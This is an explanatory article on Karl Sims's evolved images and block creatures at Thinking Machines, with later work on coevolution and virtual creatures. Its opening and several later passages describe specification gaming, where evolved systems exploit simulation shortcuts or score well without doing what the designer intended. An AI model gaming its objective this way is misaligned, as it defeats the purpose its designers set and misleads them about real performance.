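# Karl Sims's evolved virtual creatures and artificial life at Thinking Machines Corporation

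## What was Karl Sims doing at Thinking Machines, and how did he evolve pictures?

Karl Sims (born 1962) is a computer graphics artist and programmer who works in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution and growth in computers or other artificial systems. He is best known for simulated creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and nervous systems he bred together in 1994 on a supercomputer at Thinking Machines Corporation, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A program scored the creatures, kept the best and bred altered copies, so Sims did not design their movements himself. Some scored well in ways he had not intended, and writers on AI still cite them as an early case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its author wanted. Sims had worked out much of the method earlier on plants and pictures, which a person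 judged by looking at them on a screen.

### An artist at a computer company

Sims earned a life sciences degree from MIT in 1984. "They weren't hiring a lot of biology majors," he told Bauman (2025) about Thinking Machines in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*. But he had also taken computer graphics classes, and his roommate worked at the company. The roommate, Brewster Kahle, who later founded the Internet Archive, introduced him to Danny Hillis, one of the company's founders.

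Hillis had conceived the company's product, the Connection Machine, as a graduate student. Until then, computers had mostly had a single processor that completed instructions one at a time, according to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995). Hillis's design had 64,000 very simple processors, which all carried out the same instruction at once on different pieces of data. Such a machine is hard to program and poorly suited to many tasks, but it does well when the same small calculation has to be run on a great many pieces of data. Producing a picture is one such task, because each of its thousands of dots (pixels) needs a colour. Sims now likes to call the machine a "refrigerator-sized GPU", after the graphics processors in present-day computers, as he told MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Karl Sims Podcast*. He made his evolved pictures on the second model, the CM-2.

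Sims's title was artist in residence. He told Bauman that his job was to show off the computer with simulations and graphics, though he also wrote graphics tools and reported bugs in the software.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Karl Sims* (1998), a profile for the fellowship it awarded him, lists two periods at Thinking Machines, 1984–87 and 1990–96. The first seems too long, because according to a biography printed with one of Sims's own papers, he left after a year to study at the MIT Media Lab, where he took a master's degree in 1987. He then worked in California, at Whitney/Demos Productions and at Optomystic, a Hollywood firm that he co-founded and that was a customer of Thinking Machines. At Optomystic he made *Particle Dreams* (1988), an animation with a waterfall, a snowstorm and an explosion. He made *Panspermia* (1990) after he returned to Thinking Machines.

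The later period, which has Sims at Thinking Machines until 1996, is possible even though he remembers the company closing around 1994. In August 1994 it filed for Chapter 11, which lets an American firm keep trading under court protection while it reorganises. HPCwire's *Thinking Machines Cuts Staff by Third/Reorganizes Under Chapter 11* (1994) reported that the company had laid off about a third of its 425 employees and promised to keep supporting customers. Fifteen months later, Thinking Machines Corporation (1995) still had 180 employees, announced four profitable quarters in a row and planned to re-emerge as a software firm. Sims's job cannot have lasted far into 1996, because a biography for that year's SIGGRAPH graphics conference, kept in the ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives' *Karl Sims*, already describes him as working independently. In the same year he founded GenArts, which sold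 visual-effects software to film studios.

### Plants from 21 numbers

*Panspermia* shows a form of plant life that spreads from planet to planet, and Sims needed forests of it. He wrote a program that grew a plant from a list of numbers. According to Fifield's *Artificial Creativity* (1994), he first changed the numbers one by one to see what each did, but this took too long. He then wrote another program that changed the numbers at random, so he only had to pick the plants he liked. "I started to think of these as genes," he told Unger (1999) in *Taking Over the Joystick of Natural Selection*.

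*Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims 1991) gives the full account, using terms from biology. The *genotype* is the coded information that parents pass on, here the list of numbers. The *phenotype* is what grows from it, here the plant. *Mutation* is random change in the genotype during copying. *Selection* determines which phenotypes reproduce, and *fitness* is the measure used to select them. Because selection acts on the plants, a person can do the selecting without knowing what any of the numbers mean.

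An ordinary genetic algorithm searches by repeatedly keeping the best candidates and breeding varied copies of them, using a formula called the fitness function to score each candidate. Sims had no formula for a good-looking plant, so he let the viewer judge by eye. This method is called interactive evolution, and others had used it before him. Richard Dawkins had bred branching stick figures, his "biomorphs", this way in the 1980s, and the artist William Latham and the mathematician Stephen Todd had bred computer sculptures. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) names Latham and Todd as the pioneers of evolutionary art and lists Sims and Dawkins among the other early contributors. Sims credited Dawkins, Latham and Todd.

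His plants had 21 parameters, covering such things as branching and scale. Growth rules combined them with each segment's place in the branching structure to settle how fast the segment grew, when it budded and in which directions. To make a child, the program first expressed every parameter as a value between 0 and 1 and then went down the list:

- with probability *m*, add to the value a random amount between −*d* and +*d*, and bring the result back into range if it has left it;
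- otherwise copy the value unchanged.

Sims found *m* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4 useful, and remarked that both are far higher than anything in nature. With those settings, about four of a plant's 21 genes change in each child, by up to two-fifths of their range, and fewer than one child in a hundred is an exact copy. High settings help because a breeder choosing among twenty plants on the screen needs to see differences between them.

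Two plants could also mate. Most often, Sims had the offspring inherit each gene from either parent with equal chance. If the parents differed in all 21 genes, this allowed 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. Acceptable plants usually emerged within 5 to 20 generations.

### Equations that can grow

However long such breeding continues, it can only reach plants that the 21 numbers are able to describe. There is no way for a 22nd parameter to appear, or a new rule of growth. Sims regarded this as the main limitation of the plants, and for pictures he gave up fixed lists and used small programs as genotypes, written in the language Lisp. (He cites John Koza, who had already evolved Lisp programs to solve problems.)

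A Lisp expression is a pair of brackets containing a function followed by whatever the function works on. `(* X .3)` means X multiplied by 0.3. Anything inside the brackets can itself be an expression, so expressions can nest to any depth. If X and Y are the coordinates of a pixel, any expression in X and Y defines a picture, because a computer can evaluate it at every pixel and use the result as the brightness or colour there. For example, `(abs X)` gives the size of X without its sign. If X is zero in the middle of the screen, the picture is dark down the centre and grows brighter toward both sides.

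Mutation runs through the expression piece by piece. Among the children that `(abs X)` could have are:

- `(cos X)`, where one function has replaced another;
- `(abs (* X .3))`, where X has become an argument of a new function;
- `X`, where the argument has jumped out and taken the place of the whole;
- `(abs (abs X))`, where X has become a copy of another part of the expression;
- `(abs (mod X Y))`, where a new random expression has replaced X (`mod` gives the remainder after a division).

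Two more kinds of mutation adjust single numbers and sets of three numbers, so they apply only to expressions that already contain them. The child `(abs (* X .3))` contains .3, a parameter its parent did not have. Adding this parameter widens the space of possible pictures, because later generations can adjust it.

The child `(abs (abs X))` is longer than its parent but gives exactly the same picture. If such changes accumulated, the expressions would become huge and slow without producing better pictures, so Sims set the mutation rates to make shrinking slightly more likely than growing. An expression would then get longer mainly because someone had preferred the pictures that longer versions made. He also lowered the chance of mutation at each point as expressions lengthened, to keep children recognisably like their parents.

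For mating, Sims works an example with these parents:

`(* (abs X) (mod X Y))`

`(* (/ Y X) (* X -.7))`

One method goes through both parent expressions in step and copies whatever they share. Where they differ, it copies one parent's version or the other's, at even odds. Both parents here begin with a multiplication, so the child does too. They differ in both factors, so there are four possible children. Two are identical to the parents, and the other two are `(* (abs X) (* X -.7))` and `(* (/ Y X) (mod X Y))`. If the parents had begun with different functions, the method could not have produced a new combination. Sims compares this to two species that cannot interbreed.

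The looser method cuts a random piece out of one parent and replaces it with a random piece of the other. Sims gives the number of possible children as 61 but doesn't show the working. If every function, variable and number counts as the start of a piece, one parent has six pieces and the other seven. That allows 42 replacements in each direction, or 84 in all, and removing duplicates leaves 61 different expressions. They include all four children of the stricter method, and also some very poor ones, such as `X` alone or the number −.7, which produces a blank screen.

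### Choosing by eye

A session began with a grid of pictures, each generated from a simple random expression. The user picked one or two as parents for the next generation. Populations were small, 20 to 40 pictures, while genetic algorithms commonly used 100 to 1,000 or more. This was partly because screen space and the user's patience were limited. Sims also argued that large populations are meant to keep a search from settling on a local optimum, and that when success is a matter of opinion, there is no global optimum to miss. Interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40 generations, so a user might look through 200 to 1,600 images to find one.

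This only works if the images come quickly, and the CM-2 provided the speed. An ordinary computer attached to it did the mutating and mating, and the CM-2 then evaluated each expression for all the pixels in parallel. Each pixel had its own processor, or a share of one, which held the pixel's X and Y, and all the processors carried out the same multiplication or cosine together. Some expressions could still be too slow, so the program estimated each one's running time and threw out the slow ones before the user saw them. Even in this system, then, an automatic test did some of the selecting.

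Equations five or six lines long appeared within minutes, and Sims observed that users usually gave up trying to understand why an equation produced its picture. He printed the equations behind his illustrations in an appendix, except for one image he called "extinct" because he had bred it before the program for saving genotypes was finished.

A later paper, Sims, *Interactive evolution of equations for procedural models*, applies the method to curved surfaces in three dimensions and to patterns that change over time. For the changing patterns, the evolved equations gave rates of change. The computer advanced each pattern in small jumps, adding the rate multiplied by a time step (often 0.1) and cutting off any value that grew too large for it to handle. Sims briefly mentions that the evolved systems sometimes exploited these two approximations for interesting effects, so the resulting patterns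 depended on the shortcuts in the arithmetic as well as on the equations. This did no harm, since the aim was a pattern the viewer liked, but it matters more in a simulation that is supposed to represent real physics.

### Films and installations

Sims first used the evolved images in *Primordial Dance* (1991), a minute-and-a-half abstract film in which one picture turns into another. The program makes these transitions by blending the pictures' equations. To go from `(* X Y)` to `(* X .6)`, it keeps the part they share and blends only Y into .6. This changes the image's structure along the way, whereas an ordinary dissolve would fade one picture into the other. *Liquid Selves* (1992), made for Art Futura and the World's Fair in Spain, combined evolved surfaces with other techniques, including face morphing.

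*Genetic Images* (1993) exhibited the process itself, first at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. Sims (1993) writes in *Genetic Images* that a CM-2 with 32,768 processors displayed 16 pictures on an arc of screens, and visitors stood on a sensor in front of the ones they liked. Those pictures survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. Choosing one picture in sixteen five times allows over a million possible paths, so people with different tastes usually ended up with quite different pictures. In a little under two months, Fifield reports, visitors made 204,123 choices and the machine generated 1.5 million pictures, all stored as equations. That is about seven new pictures per choice, fewer than sixteen screens would suggest, presumably because several visitors were often choosing at once. The work outlived the company's supercomputer business. Ten months after the bankruptcy filing, it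 was still running on a supercomputer at a festival, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puttin’ on a Natural Interface* (1995).

Sims had left Thinking Machines by the time of *Galápagos* (1997). The exhibit used twelve computers with twelve screens in place of the single large computer, and it showed jointed, moving, three-dimensional organisms instead of pictures. A visitor bred one by standing in front of it, or crossed two by stepping on two pads. The exhibit ran at the ICC in Tokyo until 2000. When it came to the DeCordova Museum in Massachusetts, the curator, Nick Capasso, told Unger that it was "as much about eugenics as genetics".

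### Influence on later computer art

Alexander Mordvintsev, the engineer who made Google's DeepDream images, credits Sims with pioneering what were later called compositional pattern-producing networks, small neural networks that take the coordinates of a point and return a colour. He told Bauman that he traces a line from Sims through Kenneth Stanley and others to recent methods in which a network describes a whole three-dimensional scene, point by point. This is an admirer's account, though Mordvintsev added that DeepDream itself did not come from Sims. The methods are alike in that `(abs X)` is already a function from coordinates to brightness, and the later work replaced Lisp with a neural network.

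Later work kept Sims's breeding method along with his representation. Picbreeder, a website that opened in the 2000s, let the public breed images from such networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all the images these networks can make are shapeless blobs, yet users found thousands of interesting ones without a set objective. Sims had similarly noticed that his own users often got better results by following whatever looked interesting than by steering toward a goal.

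In the 1991 paper, Sims also suggested saving all the choices that people made over many evolutions and analysing them. He thought it would be a difficult challenge to build a system that could generalise from this record to what makes an image visually successful, and then produce other images that met the standard it had learned. He repeated the idea in 1993, when visitors in Paris made their 204,123 choices. Others soon tried to replace the human chooser. *Evolutionary Image Transition and Painting Using Random Walks* (2020) mentions an attempt from 1994 to automate image evolution with neural networks. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), vision-language models, which take in both images and text, use a rebuilt Picbreeder in place of people and pick parents from a numbered grid for 20 generations. They are instructed to breed images that resemble familiar objects.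 Sims had in mind a less definite standard, which no one would write down and which the system would have to infer from people's choices.

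## How are a creature's body and brain built and bred?

A visitor to *Genetic Images* could compare sixteen pictures at a glance, but judging creatures that swim or walk means watching them move. Watching a population of 300 for ten seconds each would take 50 minutes per generation. Sims thought this would need too much patience, so he wrote fitness functions and had the computer select creatures by their scores. In *Evolving virtual creatures* (1994), the genotype can grow, as his picture equations could, but it is a *directed graph*, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them.

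### A body from a few nodes

Each node specifies a rigid block's dimensions, the kind of joint that attaches it to its parent block, and how far that joint can turn before a spring force pushes it back. There are seven kinds of joint, from rigid to ball-and-socket. Each connection leads from a parent to a child and specifies where the child attaches to the parent's surface, the child's orientation and scale, and whether the child is a mirror image. To grow the creature, the program starts at the root node, makes its block and follows the connections outward, making another block at every node it reaches.

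It may reach the same node many times. Several connections can lead to one child, and a node can even connect to itself, in which case a number in the node, the recursive limit, stops the program from going round for ever. An invented centipede shows how much this saves. Its genotype has three nodes, for a body segment, a leg segment and a head, and five connections:

- from the body segment to itself, with a limit of four, which makes a row of four segments;
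- from the body segment to the leg segment, which puts a leg on one side of every body segment;
- the same again with reflection, which puts a mirror-image leg on the other side;
- from the leg segment to itself, with a limit of two, which gives every leg a second block;
- from the body segment to the head, with a *terminal-only* flag, so that the connection applies only where the recursion has reached its limit and the head grows on the last segment alone.

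The result has 21 blocks: 4 body segments, 16 leg blocks and a head. If the body segment's connection to itself has a scale of 0.8, the body tapers, and the fourth segment is about half as long as the first. A single mutation can lengthen all 16 leg blocks. If the genotype listed each block separately, the same change would take 16 matching mutations, and a creature with only some of them would probably limp. The labels "leg" and "head" are for the reader, and the genotype doesn't mark any node as either.

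One creature that Sims illustrates in detail, an evolved swimmer with four flippers, owes much of its nervous system to the same copying.

### A brain that grows with the body

Each node of the body graph contains a smaller graph that describes the nervous system of that block. Sims calls the whole system the creature's brain, although much of it sits in the limbs. It consists of sensors, neurons and effectors (the creature's muscles), and the signals between them are positive or negative numbers.

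Joint sensors measure the angle of a joint. Contact sensors, one on each face of a block, give 1 when the face touches anything, including another part of the creature, and −1 when it doesn't. Light sensors give the direction of a light source relative to the block as three numbers. Sims switched sensors on depending on the task, using contact sensors on land and light sensors when he wanted creatures that follow a light.

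A neuron computes one of 23 functions, such as sum, product, sine, greater-than or memory, from at most three inputs. Each input is a constant or comes from a sensor or another neuron, and the neuron first multiplies it by a weight. Two of the functions are oscillators, which produce a rhythm even if their inputs never change. In most artificial neural networks, every unit adds up its inputs and passes the total through a threshold or a smooth curve. The brains of Sims's creatures, with their mix of functions, are closer to small computer programs. Sims admitted that this was probably less true to biology, but hoped it would make interesting behaviour more likely to evolve.

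An effector takes one signal, multiplies it by a weight and applies the result as a force at a joint. A joint that can turn in two directions has two effectors. Each effector's maximum strength is proportional to the cross-sectional area of the blocks on either side of the joint, while a block's mass is proportional to its volume. A creature twice as long, wide and high is therefore four times as strong but eight times as heavy, so a movement that works for a small creature may fail for a large one.

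Applying forces directly may not have been the easiest way to produce movement. Taylor and Massey rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and 2000, as described in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In their version, the signal set a target angle and the joint pushed toward it. Their early experiments indicated that useful movements evolved much faster this way.

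The genotype of Sims's four-flippered swimmer contains eight neurons, but the finished brain has 17 because the program copies a node's circuit each time it grows a block from that node. Each flipper has its own sum neuron, greater-than neuron and two joint sensors. An oscillator, a memory neuron and an absolute-value neuron appear twice, which would make sense if some part of the body occurs twice and each copy carries two flippers. The other three neurons, two of them oscillators, appear once.

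If each flipper had only its own copy of the circuit, the four might paddle out of step. The genetic language makes coordination possible by letting neurons take signals from adjacent blocks. It also allows central neurons, which belong to no block and can exchange signals with any part of the body. The swimmer has some central neurons. Its flippers make regular paddling strokes, but it is harder to say how the 17 neurons produce them. Sims remarks that such brains are difficult to analyse and may contain parts that do nothing.

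### The simulated world

By Sims's estimate, the physics was the hardest part of the program to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. Ray reports this in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which describes another version of the system, built by a zoologist.

The simulation usually takes one to five steps for every thirtieth of a second. At each step it calculates every block's acceleration from the current speeds and forces, using a method whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. It then advances the motion, estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly. The neurons update twice per step to reduce the delay when a signal passes along a chain of them.

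The program next looks for collisions. It first checks whether the rough boxes around the blocks overlap, because testing every pair of blocks exactly would be slow. When blocks collide at high speed, the program gives them an instantaneous push. At low speed a spring force separates them, and friction acts wherever surfaces touch. Blocks that share a joint may partly overlap, because otherwise their corners would jam. When testing such a pair, the program ignores the half of the smaller block nearest the joint, so that block can swing freely until its far end hits something.

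For water, Sims turned gravity off and added drag. Every exposed surface that moves meets a force

F = −k · A · v

where A is the area of the surface, v is its speed at right angles to itself, and k is a constant that sets how thick the fluid is. If a flipper is 2 units long, 1 wide and 0.1 thick, its broad face has ten times the area of its long edge, so it meets ten times the resistance when it moves face-on. A creature can push with the face and bring the flipper back edge-on, as a rower does with an oar. The water itself never moves in this model. There are no wakes or eddies, and one flipper cannot disturb the water for another. Sims considered it good enough for swimming that looks realistic.

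### Four ways to score

A test lasted perhaps ten simulated seconds and ended in a fitness score. Sims scored swimmers on speed, which he based on the greatest distance the creature's centre of mass reached from its starting point, so swimming in circles scored poorly. He gave extra weight to speed near the end of the test.

Taylor and Massey's experiments show why speed late in a trial gets extra weight. When they scored distance alone, some creatures gave one strong thrust and then coasted to a halt. These creatures beat nearly all the others in the early generations, and the population often got stuck there because no easy mutations led to anything better. Weighting late speed helped, but some runs still got stuck.

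Sims used "walking" to mean any way of moving across land. He turned gravity on, added a ground plane with friction, let each creature settle into a stable position and then scored its horizontal speed. For jumping, he measured how high the creature's lowest part rose, so waving one limb in the air did not raise the score. An alternative measure was the average height of the lowest part over the whole test.

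Sims tested each creature's ability to follow a light in several trials, with the light in a different place each time, and scored the creature on its average speed toward the light. A creature that always swims to the left may do well in one trial but cannot do well in all of them. Reversing the sign of a successful follower's light signals produces a creature that flees the light.

### One generation, step by step

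A run began with 300 random genotypes. Sims could also have started from a creature he had designed by hand, but none of his published examples began that way. Ray found that many random creatures in his version could already swim or crawl a fair distance before any selection. However, his simulated fluid sometimes gave creatures unnatural momentum, so the same may not be true of Sims's. Taylor and Massey improved the odds that a random creature could move by making oscillators more common among its neurons.

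Before testing, the program gave a score of zero to creatures that had too many blocks or whose blocks overlapped so badly that a short simulation could not push them apart. It then tested the remaining creatures in the simulated world. To save time, it stopped a test early if the creature was not moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation.

The best fifth, 60 creatures, then survived unchanged, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Each survivor had four offspring on average, but the number was proportional to fitness, so a creature with twice the survivors' average score had about eight. The program chose at random how to produce each child, with a 40% chance of mutation alone, a 30% chance of crossover and a 30% chance of grafting.

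Mutation has five steps:

1. Change some of the values in the nodes, such as a block's dimensions. Small changes are likelier than large ones, and their size depends on the current value, so a thin plate changes by less than a thick block.
2. Add a new random node, which has no effect unless a connection leads to it.
3. Change some of the values in the connections, and occasionally redirect a connection to a different node.
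4. Add some random connections and remove some existing ones. This applies only to the body graph, because each kind of neuron has a fixed number of inputs.
5. Delete whatever has become unconnected, including the node from step 2 if steps 3 and 4 have not linked it in.

The program does all this to the body graph first and then to the neural graphs, because the signals a neuron can receive depend on which blocks are next to its own. As with the picture equations, the mutation rates fall as the genotype grows.

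In crossover, the program lines up each parent's nodes in a row. It copies nodes from one row until it reaches a crossover point, then switches to the other. If the parents have nodes A, B, C, D and P, Q, R, and the switch comes after the second node, the child has A, B and R. Each connection still points to the same position in the row, so a connection from R to P, the first node in its old row, now leads to A. A connection from B to D would need a fourth node, which the child lacks, so the program picks a new target at random.

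Grafting moves a limb in one piece. The program copies the first parent, picks one of its connections at random and redirects it to a random node of the second parent, bringing along everything that grows from that node, including the neural circuits. It then deletes any of the first parent's nodes left unconnected. If the connection for the centipede's left legs now led to the swimmer's flipper, all four left legs would become flippers and the right legs would stay the same. That centipede would probably score badly, but grafting can also carry a useful limb from one line of creatures to another. The program sometimes mutates the children of two parents as well, at a lower rate.

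### Thirty-two processors

Sims bred the creatures on a CM-5, the successor to the CM-2 he had used for pictures. Creatures with different bodies and brains need different calculations, and each CM-5 processor could run its own instructions, while the CM-2's processors could not. One processor held the population and did all the breeding. It sent a genotype to each of the others, which grew the creature, tested it and sent back its fitness.

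Some creatures take much longer to simulate than others, depending on how complex they are and how they try to move. To keep the fast processors from waiting, the program began the next generation before the slowest tests had finished and left those creatures out of that round of breeding, however well they swam.

Sims writes that 100 generations of 300 creatures might take around three hours on 32 processors, which is plausible. That is at most 30,000 tests, and at ten simulated seconds each they come to 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. Sims says most tests ran in nearly real time, so 31 processors would need about 2.7 hours. Stopping hopeless tests early would shorten this, and simulations slower than real time would lengthen it. Light-following presumably took longer because each creature had several trials.

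This was a small computer by the company's standards. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) gives the CM-5's range as 32 to 16,384 processing nodes, each with a 32-megahertz processor and 32 megabytes of memory. When Taylor and Massey later rebuilt the system, a run of 50 to 100 generations with the same population size took four to eight hours on a single PC.

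### What was new

Other researchers had already used automatic search to make simulated figures move, but they had designed the figures themselves. In *Sensor-Actuator Networks*, van de Panne and Fiume (1993) built flat creatures from rigid links and chose where to put the sensors and muscles. Their "bounder" has five links, four muscles and eight on-off sensors. The program searched only for the weights in the bounder's control network, more than 200 whole numbers between −2 and 2. It tried random networks first and then improved the best ones. For their swimming fish, they used much the same drag formula as Sims did.

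Ngo and Marks, in *Spacetime constraints revisited* (1993), had used a genetic algorithm on two-dimensional figures. Their controller was a set of rules, each of which moved the joints toward certain angles when the sensor readings fell within a certain range. *A comparative study of search and optimization algorithms for the automatic control* (Fukunaga, Christensen and colleagues, 1994) reports that this method took 30 to 60 minutes to find even a simple controller for a figure made of five rods, on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. It adds that the search was inefficient because the method and the machine were partly incompatible.

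Unlike these searches, Sims's could add a leg to a figure, and it worked in three dimensions. It determined the number and shape of a creature's blocks, the joints between them, and the size and wiring of its brain. Body and brain could also adapt to each other. For example, a longer flipper might make a slower stroke worthwhile, and the slower stroke might then favour a different joint.

Ventrella also bred bodies and movements together at about the same time as Sims. His *Emergent Morphology* used a few dozen parameters to describe each three-dimensional stick figure, and the number of limbs could vary, as it could in Sims's creatures. But the joints followed fixed sine waves, and the figures had no senses, so they could not have steered toward a light.

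## What did the creatures learn to do, and how far has the method gone since?

Sims ran most of his evolutions for 50 to 100 generations and then inspected the most successful creatures. Creatures within a run often became much alike, but another run with the same fitness function could produce a completely different way of moving. The variety in his results therefore comes from many separate runs. He chose which creatures to publish and doesn't report how often each kind appeared.

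### Swimmers, walkers, jumpers and followers

Many of the swimmers paddled or wagged a tail. A few pulled themselves along with specialised sculling appendages. Others had two symmetrical flippers, or a large number of similar ones, and several many-jointed "water snakes" swam with a winding, wave-like motion. Sims put one water snake on land and evolved it further until it crawled.

On land, a surprising number of simple creatures shuffled or hobbled along quite fast. Some wagged an appendage in the air, which rocked the body forward. Others moved like inchworms, or hopped by raising and lowering arm-like structures. Sims reports that some used one or more leg-like appendages to crawl or walk, and that others had a lizard-like gait on the corners of their blocks. According to an online encyclopaedia's entry on Sims, his creatures never walked, but the entry may use a stricter definition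 of walking than he does.

Jumping produced fewer strategies, all of them fairly simple. The light-followers were more varied. Some swimmers evolved steering fins that turned them toward the light, while others adjusted the angle of their paddles as they stroked. Some followed the light reliably, but others failed to turn when it was in certain positions. Because the score was an average over several trials, a fast creature that sometimes failed to turn could still beat a slow one that always turned. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015) notes that later researchers have adopted many of these behaviours as benchmarks.

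### Two creatures and a cube

In a second 1994 paper, Sims made the creatures compete. Each creature's score now depended on an opponent that was also evolving, an arrangement called coevolution. He hoped this would produce more complex and interesting behaviour than a fixed test would.

Two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and have eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. One light shines from the cube and another, of a different colour, from the opponent's centre of mass, so a creature can evolve separate senses for the two. At the end, the program measures the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point on each creature. If these distances are d1 and d2, the first creature scores

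f1 = 1 + (d2 − d1) / (d1 + d2)

and the second creature's score follows by swapping d1 and d2. With distances of 0.5 and 1.5, the first creature scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the second scores 0.5. The two scores always add up to 2. A creature can therefore gain by holding its opponent off as well as by getting closer. If the first creature stays at 0.5 but pushes the other back to 4.5, its score rises to 1.8. When both creatures touch the cube, the one that surrounds it more wins.

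Sims also had to decide which creatures should compete against each other. If all 300 creatures in a population competed against one another, each generation would need 44,850 contests. Random pairs would need only 150, but a poor creature might then survive because it drew a worse opponent. Sims mostly matched every creature against the best one of the previous generation, which takes 299 contests. A run of 100 generations took about four hours on 32 processors. Matching every creature against every other would have taken 150 times as many contests, or about 25 days.

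Most of Sims's runs had two species, which bred separately and competed only with each other. He found that matching every creature against the best opponent gave the most interesting results, and that two species tended to interact in more interesting ways than one. These judgements were subjective, as Sims states, because the contest has no overall measure of success. The average score is 1 in every generation, however good the creatures become, and a species can score higher just because its opponents have got worse. His preference is therefore weak evidence that one pattern of contests is better than another.

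Some species found a fairly good strategy within 10 or 20 generations, while others took many generations to reach the cube at all. To reach it, creatures stretched out an arm, rolled, crawled like an inchworm or walked on leg-like appendages. The most interesting runs were often those in which both species learned to reach the cube and then evolved ways to counter each other. Some creatures pushed the opponent away, some moved the cube and followed it, and some covered the cube. A small change in the original strategy could defeat some of these counter-strategies within a few generations. Others worked until the opposing species evolved a new strategy, and in some runs the two species alternated in the lead many times. But in one of the four runs that Sims plots, one species succeeded early and the other never evolved an effective counter-strategy.

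Sims later collected the best creatures from many runs and had them play each other. The overall winner was a two-armed creature that quickly batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat a single arm that pushed the cube away and then used its light sensors to follow the cube. A larger creature could walk away with the cube, but was often too slow to reach it first. A crab-like creature walked well, but it continued past the cube and over its opponent.

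Most of the creatures did the same thing whatever their opponent did. Only a few could reach for the cube wherever it went. Sims suggested that it was easier for a population to adapt over generations than to produce individuals that adapted during a contest. He thought more species might help, because an individual would then have to beat many different strategies.

### Hillis's sorting networks and their parasites

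Sims cites an earlier experiment at Thinking Machines in which success was easier to measure. Hillis bred sorting networks in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990). A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For 16 numbers, the shortest known network had 65 comparisons in 1962, and by 1969 mathematicians had reduced this to 60.

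Hillis bred 65,536 sorting networks at a time on a Connection Machine, placing them on a grid where nearby networks mated. A genotype could produce 60 to 120 comparisons. He started every network with the same 32 comparisons, because most of the best known networks share them, and chose the rest at random. He scored each network by the share of test sequences it sorted correctly.

After up to 5,000 generations, Hillis's best network had 65 comparisons. He saw two causes for the poor result. Large parts of the population settled on reasonable networks that couldn't improve without first getting worse. Almost every surviving network also soon passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer distinguished good networks from better ones.

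He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences and scored a point for every sequence that the network at its place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and those networks began to lose. The populations stopped getting stuck, even over tens of thousands of generations, and the best network now had 61 comparisons, one more than the record of 60. That record still stood when Sergeev (2018) wrote *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks sorting 16 elements*.

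A drop from 65 comparisons to 61 is stronger evidence for coevolution than Sims's impressions of his contests. But Hillis also tried tests that varied over time or across the grid without evolving, and he gives no results for those, so part of the improvement may have come just from varying the tests.

Coevolution can also fail if one side becomes too strong. Once every parasite defeats every network, all the networks score the same, so selection can't favor any of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) calls this problem disengagement and reports that less aggressive parasites may help with sorting networks. Sims's contest is less prone to it because a loser that gets close to the cube still outscores one that stays far away, though one of his species still never caught up.

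Sims's method might have needed more generations. His plots cover 100, whereas the competing predator and prey robots in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) kept developing more complex behaviour up to generation 90,000.

### Rebuilding the creatures, and teaching them more

In 2001, Taylor and Massey published a reimplementation that evolved swimmers and crawlers on 400-megahertz PCs with a commercial physics program. They used rounded cylinders instead of blocks and generally limited a creature to between 4 and 10 parts. Many of the swimmers were snake-like, and others pushed with appendages or turned like a corkscrew. Taylor and Massey often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if the creatures seemed interesting, so their own taste shaped the results. Their work showed that the method needed neither a supercomputer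 nor Sims's own physics code, but their creatures didn't behave in more complex ways than his.

In *Open-Ended Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Lessin, Fussell and Miikkulainen (2013) define behavioural complexity as the number of distinguishable behaviours a creature has. By this count, most of Sims's creatures have one behaviour, and his best light-followers have perhaps four. They report that other researchers matched that number in the following 19 years but never clearly exceeded it. Even creatures evolved to fight each other were only following a target, while the program counted collisions as damage.

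Lessin and colleagues got further by teaching a creature ten skills in a planned order. It first learned to move forward, turn left, turn right, turn toward a light and move to it. It then learned to strike the ground, attack the light, turn away from it, retreat, and choose between attack and retreat. After each skill, the program locked the neurons responsible and let later skills switch them on or off with a single signal. If two conflicting skills were active, such as the left and right turns, the more active one suppressed the other.

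For the tenth skill, the creature had to attack a harmless target and flee from a dangerous one. Under simpler scoring, creatures evolved that reacted the same way to both. The researchers therefore tested each creature with both targets in *n* directions and used the fitness function

fitness = (f+ + 2n · f−) / (2n + 1)

where f+ is the average of the better score in each direction and f− is the average of the worse. Suppose there are four directions. A creature that attacks perfectly but never flees scores 1 with one target and 0 with the other, so its fitness is 1/9. A creature that handles both targets perfectly has a fitness of 1.

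Lessin and colleagues conclude that they roughly doubled the state of the art, since the first five skills match Sims's light-followers and the other five are new. That holds by their definition, but much of the progress came from people choosing the skills, their order and which ones conflicted. The result is little evidence of whether creatures would have become more complex if evolution had just run for longer. Body and behaviour also adapted to each other less than in Sims's system, because the creature's body segments and joints were fixed after the first skill. A 2014 extension, which Lessin describes in Robohub's *Evolved virtual creatures as content* (2015), lets the body adapt to several skills but needs more computing.

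### From virtual creatures to robots

Sims had suggested restricting the genetic language to creatures that someone could build. Taylor and Massey recount that in 2000 Lipson and Pollack evolved crawlers made of bars and motors in simulation, then 3D-printed the bodies and snapped in the motors. The robots moved much as they had in simulation.

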